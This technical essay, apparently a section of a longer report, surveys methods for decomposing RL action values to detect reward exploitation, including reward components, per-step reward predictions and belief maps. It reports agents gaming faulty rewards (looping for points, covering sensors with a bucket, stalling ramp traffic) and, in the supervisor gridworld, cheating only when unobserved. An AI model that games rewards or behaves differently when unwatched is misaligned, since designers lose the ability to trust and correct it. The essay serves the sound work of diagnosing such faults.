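The realised-return test shows whether a predicted reward arrives, but not what it consists of. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points on its fifth move. If it flies down, it picks up a coin worth 1 point on each of its second to fifth moves. With γ at 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The two would have nearly the same colour on a heatmap, although one stands for a single late reward and the other for four smaller and mostly earlier ones. If the chest were a mistake in the reward function, a reader could not tell from the value 3.26 alone.

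Researchers have recovered the missing detail by subtracting neighbouring values, learning a separate value for each source of reward, predicting each future reward separately, and recording which states the agent expects to visit. They mostly wanted to explain or debug agents, and none of their experiments with action values tested whether the method catches an exploit. The claims about exploits below therefore come mainly from applying the methods to small examples.

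### The reward that two neighbouring values imply

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value, as with the step into cell 0 of the corridor, gives the reward that the values imply for that move:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the move ends the episode, the second term is zero. *IQ-Learn* (2021), an imitation-learning method, uses the same subtraction to recover rewards from learned action values, but with the learned policy's value instead of the maximum.

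In the pit experiment with the pit reward set to +20, the agent's last three moves had values of 17.86, 18.90 and 20. The subtraction gives the following:

| Move | Action value | Discounted next value | Implied reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 17.86 | 17.96 | −0.10 |
| 3rd | 18.90 | 19.00 | −0.10 |
| 4th, into the pit | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |

A value heatmap shows three bright moves in a row, while an *implied-reward map*, which colours each move by its value in the last column, shows one bright move and two with small penalties. A designer who meant the pit to carry a penalty of 10 would see at once where the fault is.

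The map can also help with the +5 grid, where the agents failed to explore. If an agent never stepped into the goal and its table started at zero, the implied reward for that step is 0, while the written reward is 10. The mismatch means the agent has not learned about the goal, so its preference for the pit is weak evidence about the reward function.

With exact values, the map of implied rewards only reproduces the reward function the designers wrote, which they could plot directly. The map is more useful when the reward comes from a long program or a learned model that is hard to read, or when only the trained network is available. With learned values, though, the implied reward equals the written reward plus the Bellman error, so estimation errors look like rewards. At γ = 0.99, the corridor's loop is worth 50.25, but the faulty reward behind it is only 1. If neighbouring values have independent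 errors of about 0.5, or 1%, the implied reward is typically off by about 0.7, which is nearly enough to obscure the faulty reward. Errors that neighbouring states share mostly cancel, as they do in the Bellman error, so the map can still locate the faulty reward but hides the overestimation.

Random outcomes cause a different kind of false reward. Suppose a move earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. At γ = 0.9 the move is worth 4.5. The subtraction gives −4.5 when the agent lands in the good state and +4.5 when it lands in the bad one. Only their average equals the true reward of zero, so *IQ-Learn* averages over next states to recover the reward for an action. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) steadies training by clipping and rescaling implied rewards before training a reward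 network on them. But on a map, clipping could cut off the spike a designer is looking for.

Implied rewards work best for exposing a large reward in an odd place, and much less well for exposing loops. In the corridor, the map would show 10 for the step into the goal and 1 for the step into cell 0, and a reader might dismiss the 1. It outweighs the goal only because the agent can collect it repeatedly, and the subtraction removes that accumulation. The map can also look strange when nothing is wrong, because some additions to a reward leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

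### One value for each source of reward

Many written rewards are sums of separate terms. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, where an agent's reward added up more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth. Their method keeps the terms apart during training, so that the agent learns one action value for each:

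$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $R_c$ is the reward from source c. The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's component values from the other's and draw the differences as bars. If there are too many bars to take in, they keep the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined.

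Suppose the corridor's programmer had recorded the goal reward and the reward for entering cell 0 separately. At γ = 0.9, the values in cell 3, the first cell from which the agent never finishes, would split like this.

| Action | From the goal | From entering cell 0 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Right | 3.87 | 0 | 3.87 |

The totals are close, but they come from very different sources. A heatmap of the goal component for the agent's preferred moves would be zero in cells 0 to 3 and rise from 4.30 in cell 4 to 10 in cell 12, so it would show the cells from which the agent never reaches the goal. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) computes similar maps for a robot. Its networks give every pixel of the camera image a value under each reward term, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest sum.

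The components are only meaningful if the agent learns them together. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each one with

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,\bigr], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

All components use the same next action, $a^+$, the one that is best overall, so each predicts its share of the reward from what the agent will really do. For tables, Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components converge to the correct values. An earlier method, HRA, instead uses the next action that is best for each component separately. On a small map with treasure and gold, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. For bumping into the wall, the treasure component still predicted the treasure and the gold component predicted a trip to the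 gold, so that action had the highest total, although the agent went on to collect neither. The learning method caused this behaviour, but someone who saw only the behaviour might have blamed the reward.

The second test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The reward includes a landing bonus, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and *shaping rewards*, which are extra terms meant to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the pad. Agents trained with the joint update landed safely. Near the pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined their actions, and the crash penalty had little effect, even though the danger of crashing should have mattered most there. The agents weren't exploiting the reward, since they did land, but a designer can see that they were following the shaping rewards and might keep doing so in a situation where those rewards no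 longer lead to a safe landing.

Splitting the value also makes it easy to check signs. A term that only gives penalties cannot have a positive value, but HRA agents learned huge positive values for some of these terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. Positive values from other terms could have hidden the error in the total.

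MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the approach to actor-critic agents. A straightforward version performed much worse than the standard algorithm on eight simulated control tasks, but a version with two corrections performed slightly better than the standard algorithm overall. They also warn that a large component isn't necessarily important. A component that adds 50 to the value of every action in a state makes a tall bar but doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. They therefore measure each component's *influence* by removing it and calculating how much that changes the direction in which the actor would adjust its action.

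They also ran the realised-return test on each component separately. In Lunar Lander most predictions matched the actual returns, but after touchdown the prediction for the landing bonus went flat while the actual return did not. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations stay the same during the wait, so the network could not predict how soon the bonus would come. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions. A reward term that the agent exploits would pass this test, because its predicted return would match the actual return.

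Component values describe the agent's current policy, so MacGlashan and colleagues caution that changing the weights of the reward terms does not show what a retrained agent would do. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, the goal component is zero for both moves, because an agent that steps right turns round on its next move and heads for the loop. Deleting the cell 0 component from the table would leave a tie at zero, but retraining without the faulty reward would send the agent to the goal.

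Reward components reveal an exploit when the faulty reward has its own term, or when one term outweighs the term for the real task. They don't reveal a fault within a single term. For the robot arm that flipped a Lego block, a bar for height would be tall whether the arm stacked the block or turned it over. If the corridor's programmer had recorded both rewards under "progress", cell 3 would show one bar of 4.26 and one of 3.87, the same values as the totals. The plot also has no bar for a penalty that the designers forgot to include.

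*IR$^3$* (2026) handles rewards that have no written terms to separate. It reconstructs a reward function as a neural network, then trains a sparse autoencoder to express that network's internal signals as combinations of a few features. The reward is a weighted sum of those signals, so each feature contributes a definite share of it, and an auditor can look for features linked to known kinds of reward hacking. The method splits rewards, not action values, so it does not show how a feature's reward builds up over later steps.

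### What people learn from component values

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether such bars help people without training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack something in one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. Its reward had six terms, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The 124 participants predicted the agent's next target, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, one saw bars with the value of each term, one saw saliency maps, and one saw both bars and maps. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that affect the network most. At the end, every participant wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions.

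Participants who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly between decision points. At three of them, the group with no explanations did best and the group with both did worst, apparently because it had too much to consider.

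One result comes close to detecting a faulty value. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it seemed never to attack a friend if it had another option. It learned with SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, and that policy sometimes attacked friends at random. Only 8 participants noticed that the predicted penalties were too high, and all 8 had seen the bars. The bars therefore revealed an error that behaviour alone did not, but most people who had them still missed it. The error was also in the value estimates, and the reward itself was sound.

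In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can tell what an agent has learned to prioritize, a question closer to reward exploitation. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pacman, each with different weights on the reward terms. Participants judged which of two reward terms, such as speeding up or changing lanes, an agent prioritized. Some saw component bars beside still images, and others saw short videos without bars. In each group, half saw situations chosen because the agent's decision mattered a lot, and half saw random situations. After screening, 127 people remained in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

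The bars improved accuracy in both games (p < 0.02 for the highway, p < 0.001 for Pacman). They helped even when priorities were close, as with one driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The average success rates for that agent were as follows:

| Situations shown | With bars | Without bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen for importance | 55% | 26% |
| Picked at random | 44% | 18% |

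Even the best group was right only about half the time. People who saw the bars were not much more confident than those who watched videos, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a reader has understood the plot.

This study is limited evidence about exploits, for two reasons. First, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the bars unusually well because participants ranked the same terms that the bars display. Second, the agents learned with HRA, whose components need not match the rewards the agent later collects. Participants could rank the priorities correctly from such bars, but a designer who compared the bars with realised returns might find faults that the policy doesn't have. More generally, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

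*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a test in which several agents are trained in one environment, each on a different reward function, and users try to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Researchers could adapt this test to measure directly how often people spot exploitation by including a reward function with a known error and using a value plot as the explanation.

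### Predicting rewards one step at a time

Towers and colleagues split the value by time instead of by source. Their network predicts each of the next N rewards separately and puts everything later into one final number:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_0] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_1] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R_{N-1}] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_i\Bigr]$$

$R_0$ is the reward for the move itself, $R_1$ is the reward for the next move, and so on. For the drone, the terms for flying up are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26, and those for flying down are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. The network learns these terms by a form of bootstrapping, in which the first prediction moves towards the reward the agent has just received and each later prediction moves towards the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list.

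An existing deep Q-network cannot supply these numbers, because many series of rewards have the same sum. Towers and colleagues used trained agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers for new networks that also learned the predictions. The new agents approached or matched their teachers' scores. In one set of runs with N = 25, they scored 399, 1,444 and 2,756 in the three games, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the teachers. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary deep Q-network (248 steps per second instead of 274). The predictions are for the new agent, so a designer who suspects the old agent of an exploit should first check that the new one behaves the same way.

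With N = 40, the Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every 8 to 9 steps, and the Breakout agent predicted one every 15 steps. Rewards in these games are clipped to 1, so each prediction is roughly the probability of scoring at that step. In Space Invaders, the predictions for the first two rewards formed sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while those for the third and fourth were spread over several steps because the timing of these rewards was less certain.

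A repeating exploit should produce the same kind of series. If each lap takes k moves and earns the same reward r, the predictions should peak every k steps, and their discounted sum is the value of the loop, r/(1 − γᵏ). In the corridor, with the discounting divided out, the predictions for stepping left from cell 1 are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on without end. For stepping right from cell 4, they are eight zeros, a single 10 and then nothing. The action values alone, 5.26 for left and 4.30 for right, don't show this difference.

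Towers and colleagues did not test the method on an exploited reward, and their examples show that a regular series of rewards can be harmless. A player can only shoot aliens or hit bricks every so often, so good play also produces rewards at regular intervals. The series is more suspicious if the designers expected a fixed number of rewards. In Armstrong's box-moving task, the designers wanted the robot to push one box into the hole, so a prediction of two rewards would expose the plan to get around the monitor before the robot carried it out.

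The method misses exploits that lie beyond its horizon. For an agent that earns the same reward at every step, 67% of the value at γ = 0.99 comes after the first 40 steps and is combined into the final number, which doesn't show when each reward arrives. To look further ahead without a larger network, Towers and colleagues sum the rewards over groups of several steps. This can hide a short loop, because with groups of two, the corridor's 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, which looks like a steady reward. The series also contains only amounts and times, so it would not reveal an exploit that yields the expected reward at the expected time, such as flipping the Lego block instead of stacking it.

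In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict events as well as rewards. They tested this on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off before it runs out of fuel, with traffic that sometimes delays it. They trained the taxi's policy first, then trained separate predictors for events such as pickup, refuelling and failure. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first. If each type of event has a fixed reward, multiplying its probability by that reward and adding up the results gives the expected reward at each step, so a designer can see which events the reward is expected to come from and when.

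Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using these predictions to adjust the reward, for example by raising the penalty for an empty tank so that the taxi also refuels when it has 10 units, but they did not try it. When they compared the predictions with exact probabilities, the mean squared errors were below 0.0006. The largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected, so a surprising prediction for one unusual action needs checking. The predictors also cover only the events that someone has listed, so they will probably miss an exploit that nobody has imagined.

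### Recording where the agent expects to go

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, avoid having to choose events by keeping track of every state. For each action in each state, their agent learns a *belief map*, H(s,a), which holds the expected discounted number of times it will later take each action in each state. They update the map alongside the action value, at the same moment and with the same step size:

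$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map that is 1 for the action just taken and 0 elsewhere, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state. The rule is ordinary Q-learning with the reward replaced by a count of visits.

That similarity leads to a useful guarantee. If R(x,u) is the reward for action u in state x, then

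$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\;R(x,u)$$

The proof is by induction. When the map and the action values all start at zero, both sides of the equation are zero. Each update mixes old and new numbers in the same proportions on both sides, so two equal sides stay equal. The map therefore accounts for the agent's learned value at every stage of training, even while that value is still wrong. The guarantee holds when the values are stored in tables and rewards depend only on the state and action.

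In the corridor, once learning has settled, the map for stepping left from cell 1 contains 5.26 for that step, 4.74 for stepping right from cell 0, and zero for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the action value, 5.26 × 1 + 4.74 × 0 = 5.26. The loop is easy to recognise because a single visit counts for at most 1, so any entry above 1 means that the agent is predicted to repeat that step.

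A belief map can also reveal faults that reward components don't show. If both of the corridor's rewards belonged to one term, the map would still show that all the value in cell 3 comes from stepping into cell 0. For the Lego arm, it would show whether the agent expects the block to end up on top of another or upside down, but only if the state records the block's position and orientation. Unlike the method of Towers and colleagues, the map doesn't preserve timing. At γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.43 could mean that the agent is certain to take that action eight moves from now or that it has a 43% chance of taking it immediately.

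### Why the values alone cannot show the agent's intentions

Yau and colleagues use a small counterexample to prove that no method can, in general, work out from a trained agent's action values what future the agent expects.

An episode starts in state s₀, where one move leads to s₁ and the other to s₂. In each of those states, the agent can end the episode with a move that gives a reward of 2 or one that gives a reward of 1. The first move gives no reward, and rewards are not discounted. After training, the agent will take the move with reward 2 in whichever state it reaches, so both first moves are worth 2, and the value of s₀ is 2 whether the agent goes through s₁ or s₂. An explanation method that takes only this value as input must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a correct explanation after the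 fact when a task has more than one optimal policy.

This ambiguity matters most for detecting exploits when one of the two rewards is a mistake. If the reward of 2 beyond s₁ is intended and the reward of 2 beyond s₂ is an error, the value at the start is 2 whether the agent pursues the intended reward or exploits the error. Yau and colleagues found a similar tie in a standard taxi task, where comparing the belief maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different routes that were equally good.

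The theorem concerns what one can infer from the values alone, and a designer often has more information. Someone with the whole table, the rules of the map and a fixed way of breaking ties can trace the agent's path. The theorem does not apply when only one policy is optimal. Ruggeri and colleagues also trained their predictors after the policy was finished, which does not contradict the proof because the predictors learned from new experience and not from the values.

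A belief map shows which outcomes the learned value was built from, and these can differ from what happens when the agent runs. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating future games would not have revealed that distorted expectation. Comparing the map with a run could also separate an exploit from an overestimate, since the two differ in whether the expected states occur.

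The main obstacle is the size of the belief maps, which grows with the square of the number of action values. The pit experiment's grid has 100 action values, so its maps would need 10,000 entries. Yau and colleagues say that their method suits problems small enough for tables. They also trained neural networks to predict the maps for a taxi task and a pole-balancing task, and the results looked sensible. But a network starts with random outputs rather than zeros, so the proof no longer holds, and the map may show an intention that the agent's action values do not contain.

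## What the plot cannot show when the reward is wrong

Component values, reward series and belief maps all break down the written reward that an agent expects to collect. The intended reward is not part of the calculation, so an agent's values can be perfectly accurate even when it is exploiting a mistake in the written reward. The +20 agent from the pit experiment does well on every check of learning quality. It passes the realised-return test, its Bellman errors along the route are zero, and its arrows agree with the exact solution.

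Suppose the designers now say that the two cells are gold mines and that they want the agent to earn +20 there. The table of values stays the same, because the rules of the map, the written reward and γ determine the optimal values. A reader therefore can't use the plot alone to distinguish two tasks that differ only in the intended reward. A peak at the pit looks wrong only to a reader who knows that a pit is a bad place to end up. Such knowledge helps a lot on small maps with familiar objects, but it can fail even there.

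### A peak where the reader expects one

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small garden in which the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent steps into that cell, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered, including the dry ones.

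In an invented example with ten plants, each worth 1 per step, an agent that walks a round passing each plant every 20 steps keeps each one wet about 76% of the time and earns an average of 7.6 per step. Standing in the bucket earns more, 10 per step, even though half the plants dry out within 23 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network, and the actor-critic method A2C on the task for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering. The published results are returns, so the shape of a value plot has to be inferred. If a researcher plotted the agent's highest action value against the number of plants that appear watered, the curve should rise to its maximum where all of them do. An agent that actually watered the plants would produce a curve of the same shape, because the horizontal axis is the agent's observation, which the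 exploit corrupts.

In a simulator, designers can address this problem by plotting the values against the true state. On a map of the agent's position, drawn with every plant dry, the bucket cell would still be bright. Designers can't draw this map for a robot that has only its own cameras, and would need a separate sensor to measure the true state.

The bright bucket cell on the heatmap does not show whether the agent is exploiting the reward. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket is a bad thing and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. A reader of the heatmap has the same problem, because a sprinkler switch that kept every plant wet would give that cell the same value. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the plants are actually wet.

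### Variables missing from the axes

Another of these gridworlds has a supervisor who is present in half of the episodes, at random. Reaching the goal is worth 50 and each step costs 1. A shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30, but only when the supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time. Both trained agents took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

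Suppose the long way takes ten moves and the shortcut four. Without discounting, the values at the fork are as follows.

| Episodes | Shortcut | Long way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor present | 16 | 40 |
| Supervisor absent | 46 | 40 |
| Average of the two | 31 | 40 |

A heatmap that averages over the supervisor's presence has an arrow pointing along the long route, although the agent cheats whenever nobody is watching. A map of only the unsupervised episodes doesn't look suspicious either, because it shows an agent taking the shortest route to its goal. A reader can see the fault by comparing separate maps of the supervised and unsupervised episodes. That works if someone has thought of the variable, and the number of maps doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so ten variables would need 1,024 maps.

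Some harm does not appear in the plot because the written reward ignores it. In a third gridworld, the agent's shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a position from which it can't be pushed back. The designers would prefer a slightly longer route that keeps the box movable, but the reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. Both agents disregarded the box. Their values should rise smoothly towards the goal, with no unusual peak, because neither agent is seeking out anything unusual. To find the harm, one has to follow the route and see what happens to the box.

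The exploit and the intended behaviour can also have equal values. In a boat race on a small ring, the agent earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track. As in Yau and colleagues' counterexample, the height of the value doesn't show which the agent will do. In the experiment, both agents moved back and forth. Leike and colleagues attribute the fault to the reward's form, which lacks a property called potential-based shaping.

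### Potential-based shaping

Shaping rewards, like those that guided the Lunar Lander agents, can create a loop if designers choose them carelessly. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that can't do this. The designer picks any function Φ, called the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

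$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an undiscounted example. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever gives a higher return than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per state toward the goal, moving back subtracts an extra 3. These two moves then total 2 − 4 = −2, as they would without the bonus. The loop-neutral rewards in *ViStep-RL* rely on the same cancellation.

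The effect on the action values follows from the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Q\* − Φ solves the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and with γ below 1 it is the only solution. Shaping therefore lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action and the action gap stay the same, but by choosing Φ the designer can change the state's colour on a heatmap by any amount.

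In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the programmer gives cell 1 a potential of 5, cell 6 a potential of −10 and all other cells zero. Entering cell 1 then adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. Entering cell 6 subtracts 9, and leaving it adds 10.

| Cell | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after | Gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.26 | 0.26 | −0.74 | 1.00 |
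| 5 | 3.87 | 4.78 | 3.87 | 4.78 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 4.30 | 5.31 | 14.30 | 15.31 | 1.01 |

The peak beside the faulty reward is gone. The brightest cell is now cell 6, an ordinary corridor cell on the way to the goal. The best policy is unchanged and still loops between cells 0 and 1. Klassen points out the extreme case, in which the designer sets Φ equal to the optimal state values. Every state value then becomes zero, and the heatmap is blank whether or not the agent is exploiting anything.

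These shifts are present throughout training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose table starts higher by Φ(s). The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), and their heatmaps can look very different even though, for a broad class of policies, the agents behave identically.

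A reader can remove the effect by subtracting the highest action value in each state from all the values there. The result is the *advantage* of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Shaping doesn't change the advantage, so moving right from cell 1 has an advantage of −1.00 in both versions. Designers who added the shaping themselves know Φ and can instead add it back to the action values.

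Many bonuses do not have this form, however. Ng and colleagues showed that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents sometimes maximise an exploration bonus at the expense of the real task. A peak produced by such a bonus may mark a real exploit, so a reader needs to know which kind of bonus the designers used before dismissing the peak.

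### How much of the reward the values reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) establishes how much one can infer about a reward from exact action values in a known environment. The values determine the average immediate reward of every action in every state, which can be calculated with the same subtraction that produces an implied-reward map. When an action has several possible outcomes, the values don't determine the reward for each one.

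For example, a robot's move might leave a block stacked half the time and upside down the other half. The move would have the same action value whether the reward were 10 for stacking only, 10 for flipping only, or 5 for either, so no plot of action values could show which outcomes are rewarded. This ambiguity does not arise on maps like the corridor, where each move has only one outcome.

Plots that leave out more information also leave more of the reward undetermined:

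| What the plot shows | Changes to the reward that leave the plot the same |
| --- | --- |
| Action values | Moving reward between the outcomes of one action, with the average fixed |
| Advantages | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Reward shaping does not change an advantage map, because the map discards the information that would reveal the shaping. A map of arrows discards even more. A researcher who sees only the routes that an optimal agent takes can infer almost nothing about the reward in states the agent never visits.

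Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about moving from a simulator to the real world when some actions have different effects there. For any reward function, there is another that gives identical action values in the simulator but gives those actions any average reward we choose in the real world. This is possible because values learned in the simulator don't constrain the reward for events that never happen there. For example, if a door is always locked in training, the values don't depend on the reward for walking through it. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the state the agent lands in.

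Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to narrow the possibilities. If designers have the reward function as code, it is easier to change the rules of the map and recompute the values.

### A valued object may not be the goal

A value plot can mislead even when the written reward is right. In the CoinRun study described earlier, *Understanding RL Vision*, coins raised the critic's estimate, but the coin was always at the end of the level. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or just the end of the level.

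In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained actor-critic agents that were rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When it was then moved to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues something that only coincided with the reward during training. This differs from reward exploitation because ignoring the coin loses written reward as well as intended reward.

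Agents sometimes pick up a moved coin, but largely by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests this small difference may have arisen because the trained agent avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the moved-coin experiments, also tested the network from the earlier study on altered levels, where it too went past the coin. When they repeated the attribution analysis on those levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positive value. Over one full run, the value estimate rose much more when the far wall came into view than when the coin did. They concluded that the critic and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the critic assigning value to the wall and the actor having learned to move right.

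The agent's behaviour is undisputed, but the attribution result is open to two objections. The earlier network had learned from a slightly different version of the game, which showed the agent's velocity in a corner of the screen, so the coin's position was not the only change. The analysis also used the altered levels to choose the network's most important signals, and could have missed a weaker coin signal that contributed to the value. The evidence therefore supports a strong response to the wall but doesn't rule out some response to the coin. In the original study, the background shape that the network mistook for a coin stood next to a wall, which fits this reading.

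A deep Q-network agent chooses its moves from the action values, so it has no separate actor that could disagree with a critic. But the training levels are still ambiguous because the coin, the wall and the right-hand edge all appear together. A value that rises as the agent approaches them is consistent with any of the three.

Objects that help an agent earn a reward cause a similar confusion. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Only opening a chest earned a reward, but a key was valuable because a reward soon followed. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the reward. A bright patch around a key in a plot of the training mazes would not have distinguished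 an agent that collects keys to open chests from one that collects keys whether or not it needs them.

A researcher can separate the features by moving the coin away from the wall, or by removing the wall, and then plot the values again to see which change lowers them. Separating the features during training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze with cheese in one corner, agents kept relying on the location until the region where cheese could appear was quite large, so no standard amount of variation is enough. *CoinRun* instead uses an algorithm to produce two candidate rewards that both fit the training levels, and a person chooses between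 them.

### Exploitation that appears suddenly

A plot without suspicious features may come from an agent that isn't yet capable of the exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the rewards, the return under the intended reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, where the agents' behaviour also changed.

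In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

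More training could have a similar effect. In a Riverraid task that penalised jerky movement too lightly, the written and intended returns both rose at first, but the intended return fell with further training. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks where exploitation occurred, so a positive correlation offered little reassurance.

Pan and colleagues used actor-critic agents and measured returns and behaviour, so their results bear only indirectly on action-value plots. Still, it is hard to see how a plot from a small network could show that a reward is safe to use with a large one. Farquhar and colleagues later found a comparable threshold in the number of backups used to compute a table of action values. Leike and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own test environments, which can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

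Behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in values. In cell 3 of the corridor, the agent's preference flips from the goal to the loop at the twenty-fifth backup, but the two action values converge long before that.

| Full backups | Left, to the loop | Right, to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3.29 | 3.87 |
| 19 | 3.62 | 3.87 |
| 23 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
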